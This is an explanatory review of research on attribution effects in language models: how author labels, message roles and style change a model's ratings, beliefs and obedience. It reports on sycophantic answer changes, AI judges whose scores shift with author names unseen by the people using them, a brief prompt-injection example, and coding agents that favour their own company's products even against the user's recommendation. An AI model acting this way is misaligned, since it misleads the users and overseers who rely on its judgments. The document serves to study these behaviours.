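# Do language models weigh identical text differently depending on who supposedly wrote it?

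## How a model is told who wrote a text

Much of the text that large language models read comes with some indication of who wrote it. A user pastes in an essay and mentions that a professor wrote it, or a testing program gives a model somebody else's answer and asks for a mark out of ten. Researchers can change the stated or implied author, keep the text identical, and see whether the model's score, answer or action changes. Such a change is an *attribution effect*. Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in people, who judge a message partly by its supposed source.

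The effect matters because models now read a great deal of one another's work. An *AI judge* is a language model that scores or compares texts, or checks another system's actions, usually because people would be too slow or too expensive. An *agent* is a model that works in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, reads the result and chooses its next step. Developers chain these together, so that one model writes code, another reviews it and a third monitors both for misbehaviour. If the reviewer is more lenient with code presented as its own, or harsher when a competitor's name appears at the top of the file, its score partly reflects the name, and people who see only the score can't detect this.

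### One sequence of tokens

A chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for developers who run open models, even though a chat window shows separate speakers. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that software cuts text into before a model reads it. The software joins a list of messages into one string and inserts special marker tokens where each message begins and ends. One marker opens the user's turn and another opens the turn of the assistant, the part the model plays. If a developer leaves off the assistant's opening marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

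The markers differ from model to model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but the Mistral format puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while the Zephyr format gives each speaker its own marker. The experiments in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) keep a passage byte-for-byte identical and change only the markers around it. They cover several model families, because an effect that appears with such different markers cannot be a quirk of one format.

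The slot a text occupies is its *message role*. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public document on how it wants its models to behave. Under the spec, the role "specifies the source of each message" and determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

| Message role | What it is meant to hold | Standing of instructions found in it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Messages from OpenAI | Above developer and user |
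| Developer | Messages from whoever built the application | Above user |
| User | Input from the end user, or any data the developer wants the model to see | Below developer |
| Assistant | The model's own earlier output | None by default |
| Tool | Output of a program, such as a fetched web page | None by default |

Many open models have no separate developer role and use the system message instead. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, but the ranking of instructions, known as the *instruction hierarchy*, "remains fundamentally unchanged", according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Models learn this ranking through training.

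A role also indicates how the model should treat the text. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the user marker means that the text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a reply. The assistant marker means that the text is the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. The tool marker means that the model should take the text into account but never obey it.

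The application sets the role, though, and can set it wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. OpenAI lets developers send "assistant" messages that the model never produced. Hugging Face documents a common use of this, the *prefill*, in which someone else writes the opening of the assistant's turn (the first few characters of a structured record, for example) and the model continues from there. So the assistant role doesn't guarantee that the model wrote the text. The table also has no role for "a different model". When one agent passes its report to another, the developer has to put the report in an existing role, such as user, where its instructions count, or tool, where they don't.

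### Three cues to authorship

Take the sentence "The bridge can carry twelve tonnes." Its authorship can reach a model in three ways.

- **A stated label.** The user's message reads: *A structural engineer wrote, "The bridge can carry twelve tonnes."* These added words are an *attribution label*, and an experimenter can replace "a structural engineer" with "another AI model" or "you".
- **The message role.** The sentence stands alone, with no words about its author. The software places it in the assistant's turn, as if the model had already said it, or in a tool message, as if it had come back from a database.
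- **The style of the text.** No label appears and the role stays the same, but the wording points to somebody: "Based on the load tables, the bridge can safely carry twelve tonnes" reads like a chatbot, and "yeah bridge is good for 12 tonnes" does not.

A label can be a single word. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how models respond to opinions, attributes a prediction to an unnamed third party in one version of the prompt and to "I" in the other.

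Labels and roles can also carry the same information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, presented a wrong answer either as the actual return of a lookup tool or as a user's report that the tool had returned it. The user's report influenced most of their models nearly as much as the actual return did.

Style is harder to study because changing it also changes the text. If an experimenter compares a model's own prose with a person's, one may be better than the other, and the model may be responding to that difference. Ye and colleagues found that when a passage's style conflicts with its role marker, models often go by the style.

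Placing a text in the assistant's turn also doesn't guarantee that the model represents it as its own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tests 25 chat models for a "self-index", an internal signal that distinguishes the model's own messages from everyone else's. Twelve had none. In those twelve, the model's own message differed from system and user messages less than half as much as those two differed from each other. A null result from moving text into the assistant's turn may therefore mean either that the model is impartial or that it didn't represent the text as its own.

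### Ratings, beliefs and obedience

Experimenters watch for three different outcomes, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

Some ask for a rating. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models score 4,800 short statements on social and political topics, each statement once with no author named and once under each of nine descriptions of the author. (They asked how far the model agreed with a statement, which is already partly a question about belief. Other studies ask for quality alone.)

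Other studies look for a change of belief. Shapira and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and counted how often the model switched to that option. *Source deference* means accepting a claim because of the standing of its source. It is usually called *sycophancy* when the source is the user and accuracy suffers.

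The remaining outcome is obedience, meaning whether the model carries out an instruction in the text, such as "delete this folder".

A sensible reader separates judging how good a text is, believing its claims and following its instructions. Someone can think an essay is badly written and still learn a date from it. An agent that reads a shop's web page should probably believe the refund terms it finds there, but should ignore a line on the same page telling it to send the shop its user's password.

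### Measuring the effect

Let $s(x, a)$ be the score that a model gives text $x$ under label $a$. The attribution effect of label $a$ against label $b$ is the average difference over all $n$ texts in the experiment:

$$\text{effect}(a, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\,[\,s(x, a) - s(x, b)\,]$$

Both terms in the subtraction use the same text, so its quality cancels out. The formula also works for the other outcomes. For belief, $s$ can be the probability the model assigns to a claim. For obedience, $s$ is 1 if the model carries out the instruction and 0 if it does not, so the effect is a difference between two rates.

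The formula cannot show how much each label changed the score. Suppose a judge gives a set of essays an average of 70 under label $a$ and 60 under label $b$, an effect of 10 points. If the same essays average 60 with no author named, label $a$ raised the score. If they average 70, label $b$ lowered it. If they average 80, both labels lowered it, $b$ by more. Only a *blind condition*, the version of the experiment in which no author is named, can separate these cases. Germani and Spitale included one, so they could report that Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, agreed with statements 6.18 points less when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China" than when it named nobody. Comparing only Chinese and American labels would not have shown whether the Chinese label lowered agreement or the American label raised it.

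Even without an author label, a model can still pick up hints about the author from the style of a text. When the message role indicates the author, no unlabeled version is possible, because every text has to be given some role, such as user or assistant.

Averaging over many topics can also mislead, because effects in opposite directions cancel, so the average can be near zero even when the effects on some topics are large. Germani and Spitale found that, with the same Chinese label, Deepseek Reasoner's agreement was 23.19 points lower than in the blind condition on statements about the war in Ukraine and 1.17 points higher on statements about the war in Gaza.

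### When a label should matter

An attribution effect can be correct behavior. Whether a model follows an instruction should depend on who gave it, so a model that treated a command from its user the same as one from a stranger's web page would be broken. It is harder to say how much the source should affect what a model believes, because the source is evidence for a claim, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the source is right.

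Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. A source that is right 80% of the time then says B. Either B is true and the source is right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, or A is true and the source is wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The probability of B is now 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, so the model should change its answer. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the two products are 0.18 and 0.28, and the probability of B rises to only about 0.39. The model should then be less sure of A than it was, but still answer A. With two options, the model should switch only if the source is right more often than the model's confidence in its own answer, which here is 70%.

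This is Bayes' rule, applied with assumptions that may not hold in real cases. One is that the source's mistakes are independent of the model's, which is doubtful when the source is another copy of the same model or a model trained on much the same web pages. Another is that there are only two options. On a ten-option question, a wrong source has nine ways to be wrong, so it is less likely to land on B by accident. If its errors are spread evenly and the model still splits its belief between A and B alone, even the 60% source should raise the model's belief in B to about 0.85. In practice, errors cluster on the tempting wrong answer, and Shapira and colleagues supplied that answer by using a separate model to find the most plausible wrong option. A source's stated accuracy therefore doesn't by itself determine how often a model should defer to it. The stated accuracy may also be false, since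 anyone can type "this source is usually right" into a prompt.

In this test, ignoring the 80% source is as much an error as following the 60% one. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether its answer turns out to be right, since credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion sometimes turns out true. *BASIL* therefore takes two separate measurements: how far a model's probability moves when an opinion enters the prompt, and how much that move increases or reduces the model's error by Bayes' rule. The size of the move alone does not show whether it was rational.

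The case for using a label weakens when the text contains its own support. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener should believe the geologist. But if both then produce full technical cases, equally good, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at best a minor advantage. The reasoning is causal. True claims tend to have good arguments, and good arguments convince experts, so an expert's belief is a sign that such an argument exists somewhere. A reader who has the argument in hand no longer needs the sign:

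$$P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument, expert}) = P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument})$$

Yudkowsky thinks an author's expertise still matters somewhat after the reader has seen the argument. An expert is more likely to know of counter-evidence that the argument leaves out, and the reader may lack the experience needed to judge a step.

The better a reader can check a text, the less the author's name should affect the reader's judgment. Suppose that 90% of an expert's proofs are sound and 30% of a beginner's. Before reading a proof, a reader should think it 60 percentage points more likely to be sound if it is the expert's. If the reader never rejects a sound proof, catches 99% of flawed ones and finds no flaw in this one, the probability that it is sound rises to 99.9% for the expert and 97.7% for the beginner. If the reader catches only half of the flawed proofs, the figures are about 95%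 and 46%, so the name still determines whether the reader should think the proof is more likely sound than not. An AI judge that relies on the author's name when it marks a research-level proof may therefore be acting reasonably if it cannot follow the proof. Relying on the name is an error when the judge is marking a three-line sum or only judging whether a paragraph is clearly written.

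## Experiments that change the author's name and ask for a rating

In a study published in *Science Advances* in November 2025, Germani and Spitale had four models write 4,800 statements and then rate them, collecting 192,000 ratings. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a large model from the French company Mistral. Each wrote 50 one-paragraph statements of "the right position to hold" on each of 24 topics, from pandemic lockdowns to the sovereignty of Taiwan.

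Every model then rated every statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement) and gave a very short reason. The nine author labels named a person, a person from China, France or the US, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models with its home country.

### A person from China

With no author named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer, and mostly near 95%. The Chinese and American models agreed with each other's statements, which Germani and Spitale take as evidence against the popular view that AIs from different countries have rival ideologies. The exception was Taiwan's sovereignty, on which Deepseek's agreement averaged about 92% for its own statements and 56% for Grok 2's.

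(The high baseline matters for everything that follows. A statement that already scores 95 out of 100 can gain 5 points and lose 95, so any large label effect in this experiment had to be a loss.)

The label "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Deepseek's agreement fell by 6 points on average, largely because of a few topics. On the three international topics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), it was 24.4 points lower than in the blind condition, compared with drops of 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini. Germani and Spitale saw no such fall on environmental topics. Among the topics about information, the label lowered Deepseek's agreement on media freedom and government influence, but not on social media regulation or health misinformation.

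Individual cases may show why the ratings change. Deepseek rated a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 85 out of 100 when the prompt attributed it to "a person", and 0 when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The reason it gave was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 rated a defence of universal public healthcare 95 when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't fit the American system.

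Germani and Spitale conclude that a model infers what someone from a given country would be expected to think, usually the government's line, and rates the statement against that, rather than showing hostility to the nationality. If so, a model asked whether it agrees with a statement is instead judging whether such a person would say it. This interpretation is plausible, though it rests on a handful of worked examples and the models' own explanations. Germani and Spitale also leave open the possibility that the effect comes from developers training models to be cautious on political subjects. Either way, it looks like an error, because the author's nationality is not evidence about whether Taiwan should be independent.

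### A significant difference can be very small

The same experiment also compared human and AI authors, and these effects were close to zero. Attributing a statement to an unspecified language model lowered agreement, relative to the blind condition, by 0.85 points out of 100 in Mistral, 0.53 in Deepseek and 0.34 in Grok 2. The label "a person" also lowered agreement slightly in these three models, so the difference between the two labels was even smaller. In o3-mini, both labels raised agreement, by 0.67 points for a person and 0.60 for a language model, a difference of 0.07.

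Nearly all of these differences are statistically significant, because each model produced 48,000 ratings and a sample that large can detect very small differences. Significance also depends on how much the scores vary, which is why Mistral's 4.5-point fall on international topics missed the threshold while o3-mini's 2.6-point fall passed it. In *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's article about the study, Spitale says the human-versus-AI result suggests "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", but a difference of less than one point out of 100 is weak support for that claim.

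Newer models show a gap of about the same size. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing quality of documents from 0 to 10, and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Chen" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". On 90 texts written by language models, all three judges scored files with AI names 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with human names. On four texts that Popov wrote himself, AI names lowered GPT's scores by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20 compared with the name "Sergey" or no name, but raised Claude's by 0.12. The name "Chen" lowered scores by at most 0.05 points compared with "Sergey".

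Those averages conceal larger movements on single documents. The Gemini judge gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" on an exam answer in economics and 0.35 points less on an extract from a book. For Claude, on the 90 AI-written texts, less than a fifth of the variation due to labels was a steady preference for one label over another, and the rest depended on which document the label was attached to. (For the other two judges the steady part was a little over 60%.)

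Whether a tenth of a point matters depends on how the scores are used. The judges' marks for Popov's own texts all fell between 2.5 and 6.8. The largest gap between two labels on one document was 0.85 points, from the Claude judge, which is nearly half the distance between the best and worst documents in its ranking. An editor can ignore the filename when using such scores to discard obviously bad submissions, but not when ranking twenty decent ones.

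### Literary passages

Labeling a passage as human-written has a far larger effect on judgments of literature. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in each of the same styles. People and models then saw Wright's and GPT-4's passages side by side and chose the one that better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. In a second study, 14 models replaced GPT-4 as writers, and each model judged passages by all 14.

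| Judges | AI passage chosen, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, AI passages by GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, AI passages by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The label affected the models about two and a half times as strongly as it affected people. Each of the 13 models in the first study showed a stronger effect than the human participants did. Llama 4 Maverick was the least affected and GPT-3.5 Turbo by far the most. In the larger study, the effect for individual pairs of judge and writer ranged from 7 points in favour of the AI label to 70 points in favour of the human one.

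The original labels compared "GPT-4" with a celebrated author, which could have skewed the result, so Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with "AI-authored" against "Human-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" against "a human". The effect stayed about as large. Even with the blind condition, their design can't separate a bonus for the human label from a penalty for the AI label, because every labelled trial included both.

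The models also had to explain each choice, and their explanations changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented vocabulary in Queneau's science-fiction version when the label was true, but called the same vocabulary excessive when the label said an AI had written it. In the Cockney exercise, models chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time under true labels and 90% under swapped ones. They criticized it as standard English with some slang when the labels were true, but found it natural and unforced when the labels were swapped.

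To see how common this was, Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations in which one model discussed the same two passages under true and under swapped labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. Three language models then coded which criteria each explanation used and which text each criterion favoured. Arguments about vocabulary, obedience to a formal rule and fit with the genre switched to favouring the other text in roughly 30% of pairs, while arguments about clarity did so in only 9%. When a criterion switched, it favoured the text labelled as human-written at least 85% of the time. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the reversals show how the bias appears in the models' stated reasons but not what caused the choice.

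*Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026), a smaller Italian test, used ratings instead of choices. ChatGPT wrote three children's stories in the style of Roald Dahl, and four older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, rated them. The prompt attributed each story to a human, an AI or both together, and each model filled in the same questionnaire 100 times for each story and attribution, for 3,600 responses in total. On a 7-point scale for "beautiful", the stories averaged 5.34 when attributed to a human, 5.25 when attributed to both and 4.92 when attributed to an AI. On a 5-point scale for whether the story could win a literary prize, the averages were 3.09, 2.71 and 2.35, in the same order.

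The prize question is a weaker test of bias because juries may well be reluctant to give prizes to AI-written stories, which would make the label relevant to the answer. That reasoning does not apply to ratings of "beautiful". The study used only three stories in one genre and had no blind condition, and 100 runs of one model are not equivalent to 100 independent readers.

### Code, and the judge's own company

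Even if models mark AI authors down, they might make an exception for their own maker. *The Quiet Bundling*, published by the Free Systems newsletter, tested this with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.3). Both graded 25 Python snippets of varying quality, which the experimenters randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody.

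Neither agent meaningfully favoured its own company. Claude graded code about equally under the two AI names, and Codex graded code slightly higher under its own name than under Claude's. Both graded code somewhat higher under the human label, so the pro-human effect appears even in code, though weakly.

Popov's test with filenames had a similar result when the name was that of the judge's own company. On four texts of his own, the Gemini judge gave scores 0.05 points higher under its own family's name than under its rivals' names, while the GPT and Claude judges gave scores 0.04 and 0.10 points lower under theirs. On texts that the judge's own family had actually written, Gemini's preference for its own name grew to 0.16 points, and the other two judges stayed within 0.02 of zero. In Germani and Spitale's study, by contrast, three of the four models agreed less with a statement when the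 prompt named them as its author than when it named no author.

One experiment got a different result, which may be due to its wording. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used no brand names and described each item as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Each item was a set of 20 story ingredients that a model had picked from a fixed list of 200 single sentences, so it contained none of the model's own prose. Ten models from 2025 and 2026 scored the items on a 7-point scale. Items scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label. The difference was in the same direction for all ten judges and did not depend on whether the label was true.

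Chae and colleagues also had blind scores, so they could tell whether the 0.43 came from higher scores under the "own" label, lower scores under the other, or both. Six judges did both. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its score by 0.28 points under the "own" label but did not reliably change it under "another language model". GPT-5.5 lowered its score by 0.34 points under "another language model" and did not change it under "own". When the judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

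A company's name carries a reputation, and a model has to connect "Claude" with itself before the name can work as a self-label, whereas "your own" identifies the model directly. That would explain why models show little favour towards text labelled with their own brand name but some towards text labelled "your own". Nobody has yet compared the two wordings on the same texts with the same judges.

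### Author labels on retrieved documents

Labels may also affect which documents a model cites. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a collection for documents relevant to a question and pastes them into the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, labeled each pasted document "[Human]" or "[LLM]" and measured whether the model cited the one document that contained the answer. They used 500 questions from each of two standard collections.

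The cleanest version of the experiment changed only the documents' tags. When the useful document had the human tag and the others had the AI tag, 57.4% of the citations by Llama 3, a small open model, were correct. With the tags reversed, 45.7% were correct. For GPT-4, the two figures were 69.1% and 65.8%. Across models, collections and measures, reversing the tags changed citation quality by 3 to 18 percentage points, and the models always favoured documents with the human tag. Earlier studies had found that models often favour AI-written text when it has no author label, so the label and the style of the text can have opposite effects.

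The label changed which source got the credit but hardly changed the answers. In the same comparison, 80.8% of Llama 3's answers matched the reference when the useful document had the human tag, and 78.4% did when it had the AI tag. GPT-4 did slightly better with the AI tag. The effect on credit still matters to a publisher who wants to be cited, and Abolghasemi and colleagues point out that anybody could add such a tag to their own pages.

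### Why the results differ so much

Part of the contrast between a third of a point and 34 points is arithmetic, because a rating and a choice are different measurements. Suppose a judge forms a private score for each of two passages and chooses the higher. Let the difference between the two scores vary from pair to pair around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the human label be worth $g$ more than the AI label. The judge then chooses the AI passage with these probabilities, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

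$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{true labels}) = \Phi(-g/\sigma), \qquad P(\text{AI} \mid \text{swapped labels}) = \Phi(g/\sigma)$$

A gap of 34 points between these two requires $g$ to be only about $0.45\,\sigma$. If the passages usually differ by about one point in a hundred, a label worth half a point would produce that gap. Forced choices between near-equals magnify small preferences, so the 34 points don't mean that a human name adds a third to a text's score. But forced choice can't explain the whole effect, because the models in the Italian study gave plain ratings, and the gap between human and AI authors on "beautiful" was still 7% of the scale's range.

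Labels may also matter more when the judgment is a matter of taste. No fact settles whether a story is fascinating, so a judge has little besides the label to go on, whereas code can be checked by running it. In the Italian questionnaire, the label shifted the models' opinions on beauty and literary worth but had no substantial effect on their answers to yes-or-no questions about content, such as whether the story contains violence or mocks anyone's body. Some of that difference could come from the answer format, since yes-or-no questions hide small shifts. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) offers similar evidence, though it studies real authorship rather than labels.

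One of Queneau's exercises, the lipogram, complicates this. It bans a letter, here "e", and anyone can check it by looking. GPT-4's attempt broke the rule nine times. People chose it 39% of the time under true labels and only 18% when it was labelled as human. With the same change of label, models went from 29% to 64%, and GPT-4o mini praised the text for leaving out "e". Language models are known to be poor at this kind of task because they process tokens rather than letters. As with the expert's and the beginner's proofs, the label's effect seems to depend on whether the particular judge can do the check rather than on whether a check exists.

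Political content is different again, because the author label can suggest opinions that conflict with the statement being rated. "A person from China" suggests such opinions, while "an AI" suggests hardly any about wind farms or nutrition policy. This may be why Germani and Spitale found that ratings fell by 24 points with the Chinese label and by less than one point with the AI label, in the same model and on the same scale. The report on junior chess in Wales that Popov attributed to "Chen" contained little that could conflict with opinions suggested by the name.

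These experiments don't establish whether newer models are less affected by author labels, because none gave the same task to models from both 2023 and late 2026. Differences that seem due to a model's age may instead come from the subject, wording or answer format. Some results do suggest improvement. Labels influenced GPT-3.5 Turbo more than any other judge in the literary study, GPT-4's ratings moved less than those of the two smaller models in nearly all of the retrieval comparisons, and the scores from Popov's late-2026 judges moved by about a tenth of a point. But the judges in Chae and colleagues' experiment were also mostly 2026 models, and the "own" label shifted their scores by 7% of the range.

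### From a rating to behaviour in use

A rating experiment measures a model in one setting, and the result can change in another. When the filename was in the prompt, Popov's Claude judge gave the economics exam answer 3.56 with no name and 4.25 with Claude's name. A follow-up used the same model, document and labels inside Anthropic's own software. There, Claude's name made almost no difference when the text was pasted in (5.57 without it, 5.58 with it) and lowered the score when the model opened an uploaded file (4.77 without it, 4.49 with it). This was one document and one model, but it is a reason not to assume that a label effect found with a laboratory prompt will carry over to a working product. The UZH article suggests running an evaluation twice, once with the source and once without, which tests the actual pipeline.

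An agent that rates text even-handedly can still favor its own company in other tasks. *The Quiet Bundling* gave the same two coding agents tasks that required choosing an AI company. When asked to add an AI feature to a program, with no supplier suggested, Claude Code used Anthropic's software kit in more than 80% of runs and Codex used OpenAI's in essentially all. When asked to design an evaluation system for matters such as election certification or clinical trials, and to name a model as the judge, both nearly always named their own company's model. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Codex mostly followed the recommendation, but Claude Code still chose Claude 92% of the time.

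These are not attribution effects, since the author of each text stayed the same. They do show how little the grades revealed, because the agents graded a rival's code as fairly as their own and then, in the same software, gave the work to their own company.

Much of Claude's preference came from Claude Code rather than from the model. Claude Code gives the model a system prompt and a list of skills, one of which concerns Anthropic's API, and in at least one run the model cited that skill as a reason to use Anthropic's kit. When the experimenters called the same model directly, it chose Anthropic's kit in 22% of runs, and it appointed itself judge in 7% of runs where a competitor was recommended for that role.

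## Experiments that change the source and watch the answer

Researchers first have a model answer a question on its own. They then tell it that someone, such as a friend, the user, an expert or another model, favours a particular option, and ask again. They count how often the answer changes, then repeat the test with the same claim attributed to a different source. When the question has a known answer, they can also check whether the source made the model more or less accurate.

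The total number of changes is a poor measure of harm, because some of them correct mistakes. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, work out how the good and bad changes combine on yes-or-no questions. Let $a$ be the share of questions that the model gets right at first, $h$ the share of those right answers that it later abandons, and $b$ the share of its wrong answers that it corrects:

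$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,b - a\,h$$

Accuracy rises only if $b/h$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's initial accuracy, $b$ is the share of its wrong answers it gives up, and $h$ is the share of its right answers it gives up. A model that is right 90% of the time has to be nine times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one for its accuracy to stay the same. In one test, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, got 91.8% of the questions right at first. After an expert argued for the opposite answer, it corrected 70.0% of its mistakes and abandoned 27.7% of its right answers. The corrections added 5.7 points to its accuracy and the abandoned answers took away 25.4, a net loss of about 20 points.

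But much of that loss comes from the experiment's design. Tang and Lin's source always contradicts the model, so if the model is right 92% of the time, the "expert" is wrong 92% of the time. A real specialist would disagree mostly when the model had made a mistake. A developer can combine the rates $b$ and $h$ with an estimate of how often the real source is right, which makes them more useful than the fall in accuracy.

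### Friends, experts and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) used 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections: BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgments). One prompt contained a passage about the Central Bank of India, asked whether it was a nationalised bank, and added that nine domain experts had all answered no. In other versions the group consisted of friends or other language models, and it had one, three, five or nine members. The group's answer had a 50% chance of being right, and it was always unanimous and given without reasons.

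The four models were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. When nine experts were wrong, the models gave the experts' answer 36.5% of the time on BoolQ, 39.0% on StrategyQA and 63.9% on ETHICS. When nine other language models were wrong, the figures were 16.0%, 15.5% and 38.7%. Friends had about as much influence as other language models, and larger groups had more influence than smaller ones.

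These figures include errors that the models would have made anyway, because any wrong answer to a yes-or-no question matches the answer of a wrong source. With no source in the prompt, the models got 10 to 12% of the BoolQ questions wrong. Attributing a wrong answer to nine language models therefore added about 5 points of error on BoolQ, while attributing it to nine experts added about 25. On ETHICS, the models' error rates without a source ranged from 13% to 38%, so the models might have made many of the errors in the 38.7% without a source.

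Following nine experts isn't obviously a mistake, and a model can't tell from the prompt that the experimenters picked the experts' answer at random. For Llama, Bajaj and Tiganj could read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which allows a rough check. On BoolQ questions where the group was wrong, nine experts multiplied the odds of their answer by about 2,900 on average, nine language models by 40 and nine friends by 10. By Bayes' rule, nine independent sources that are each right with probability $p$ should multiply the odds by

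$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{9}$$

A factor of 2,900 is what nine experts would deserve if each was right 71% of the time. For the other language models the implied accuracy is 60%, and for friends 56%. If anything these are low opinions of the sources, given that all four models got at least 87% of the BoolQ questions right by themselves. But the calculation assumes independent errors, and nine people who read the same passage will often misread it in the same way. Nine language models probably overlap even more. (It also takes Llama's probabilities at face value.)

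Bajaj and Tiganj then gave the models conflicting answers from one human and one other language model. The models changed their answers in only 4 to 13% of cases. When they did, and the human was an expert, they switched to the human's answer 91% of the time on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. When the human was a friend, those figures were only 40%, 38% and 28%, so the models more often switched to the other model's answer.

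The result for friends suggests that expertise matters and being human does not, although the paper's subtitle says that human experts matter more than other LLMs. The paper did not test a language model with expert credentials. In Tang and Lin's experiments, the expert is "another assistant" that specialises in medicine, science or law, and the expert label still has an effect.

### Harmful and helpful changes of answer

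*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested whether a group can correct a model as easily as mislead it. Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then saw answers from six invented peers ("Mary: I go with (B)") and answered again. The peers were all right, all wrong with the same answer, or divided, with three choosing the right answer and the other three each choosing a different wrong one.

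| Model | Right answers abandoned, divided peers → all wrong | Wrong answers corrected, divided peers → all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

A unanimously wrong group raised harmful changes by 47 points, and a unanimously right group raised helpful ones by 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that these models are easier to mislead than to correct. They caution that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons, though reasons might have helped a model that couldn't solve the question.

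The baseline is a bigger problem because the divided group already favours the right answer, with three votes for it and one for each alternative. Making the group unanimously right therefore changes less than making it unanimously wrong. Qwen adopted the answer of a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong, yet measured from the divided group, it appears far easier to mislead (up 91 points) than to correct (up 43).

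Another result in the same paper is not affected by the baseline or the difference in difficulty. When the models' first answer was wrong, they switched to the group's answer 51.5% of the time if the group was right and 56.8% of the time if the group agreed on a different wrong answer. Following the group about equally often in both cases is a serious weakness, but it doesn't mean the models are more easily swayed by wrong answers in particular.

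Tang and Lin found the opposite asymmetry. When an expert disagreed, all nine models in their main comparison gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by factors of 1.1 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 11 for Claude Opus 4.8. This is probably because each prompt included an excerpt meant to settle the question, so the model could check the claim, and because there were only two options, so a model that gave up a wrong answer always switched to the right one. Even so, only Opus 4.8 exceeded its break-even ratio, and it changed only seven answers, four of them from wrong to right.

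Qu and colleagues also gave some peers a job title, such as "team leader". Giving one member of the divided group a title raised harmful changes from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered helpful ones from 32.7% to 30.4%. When the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the models moved to the titled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often if it was right and 28 if it was wrong. But the untitled peers always backed the opposite answer, so each added title also moved a vote to the titled side. The votes alone could explain that rise, so the five-point increase in harmful changes with a single title is a better guide to what a title does.

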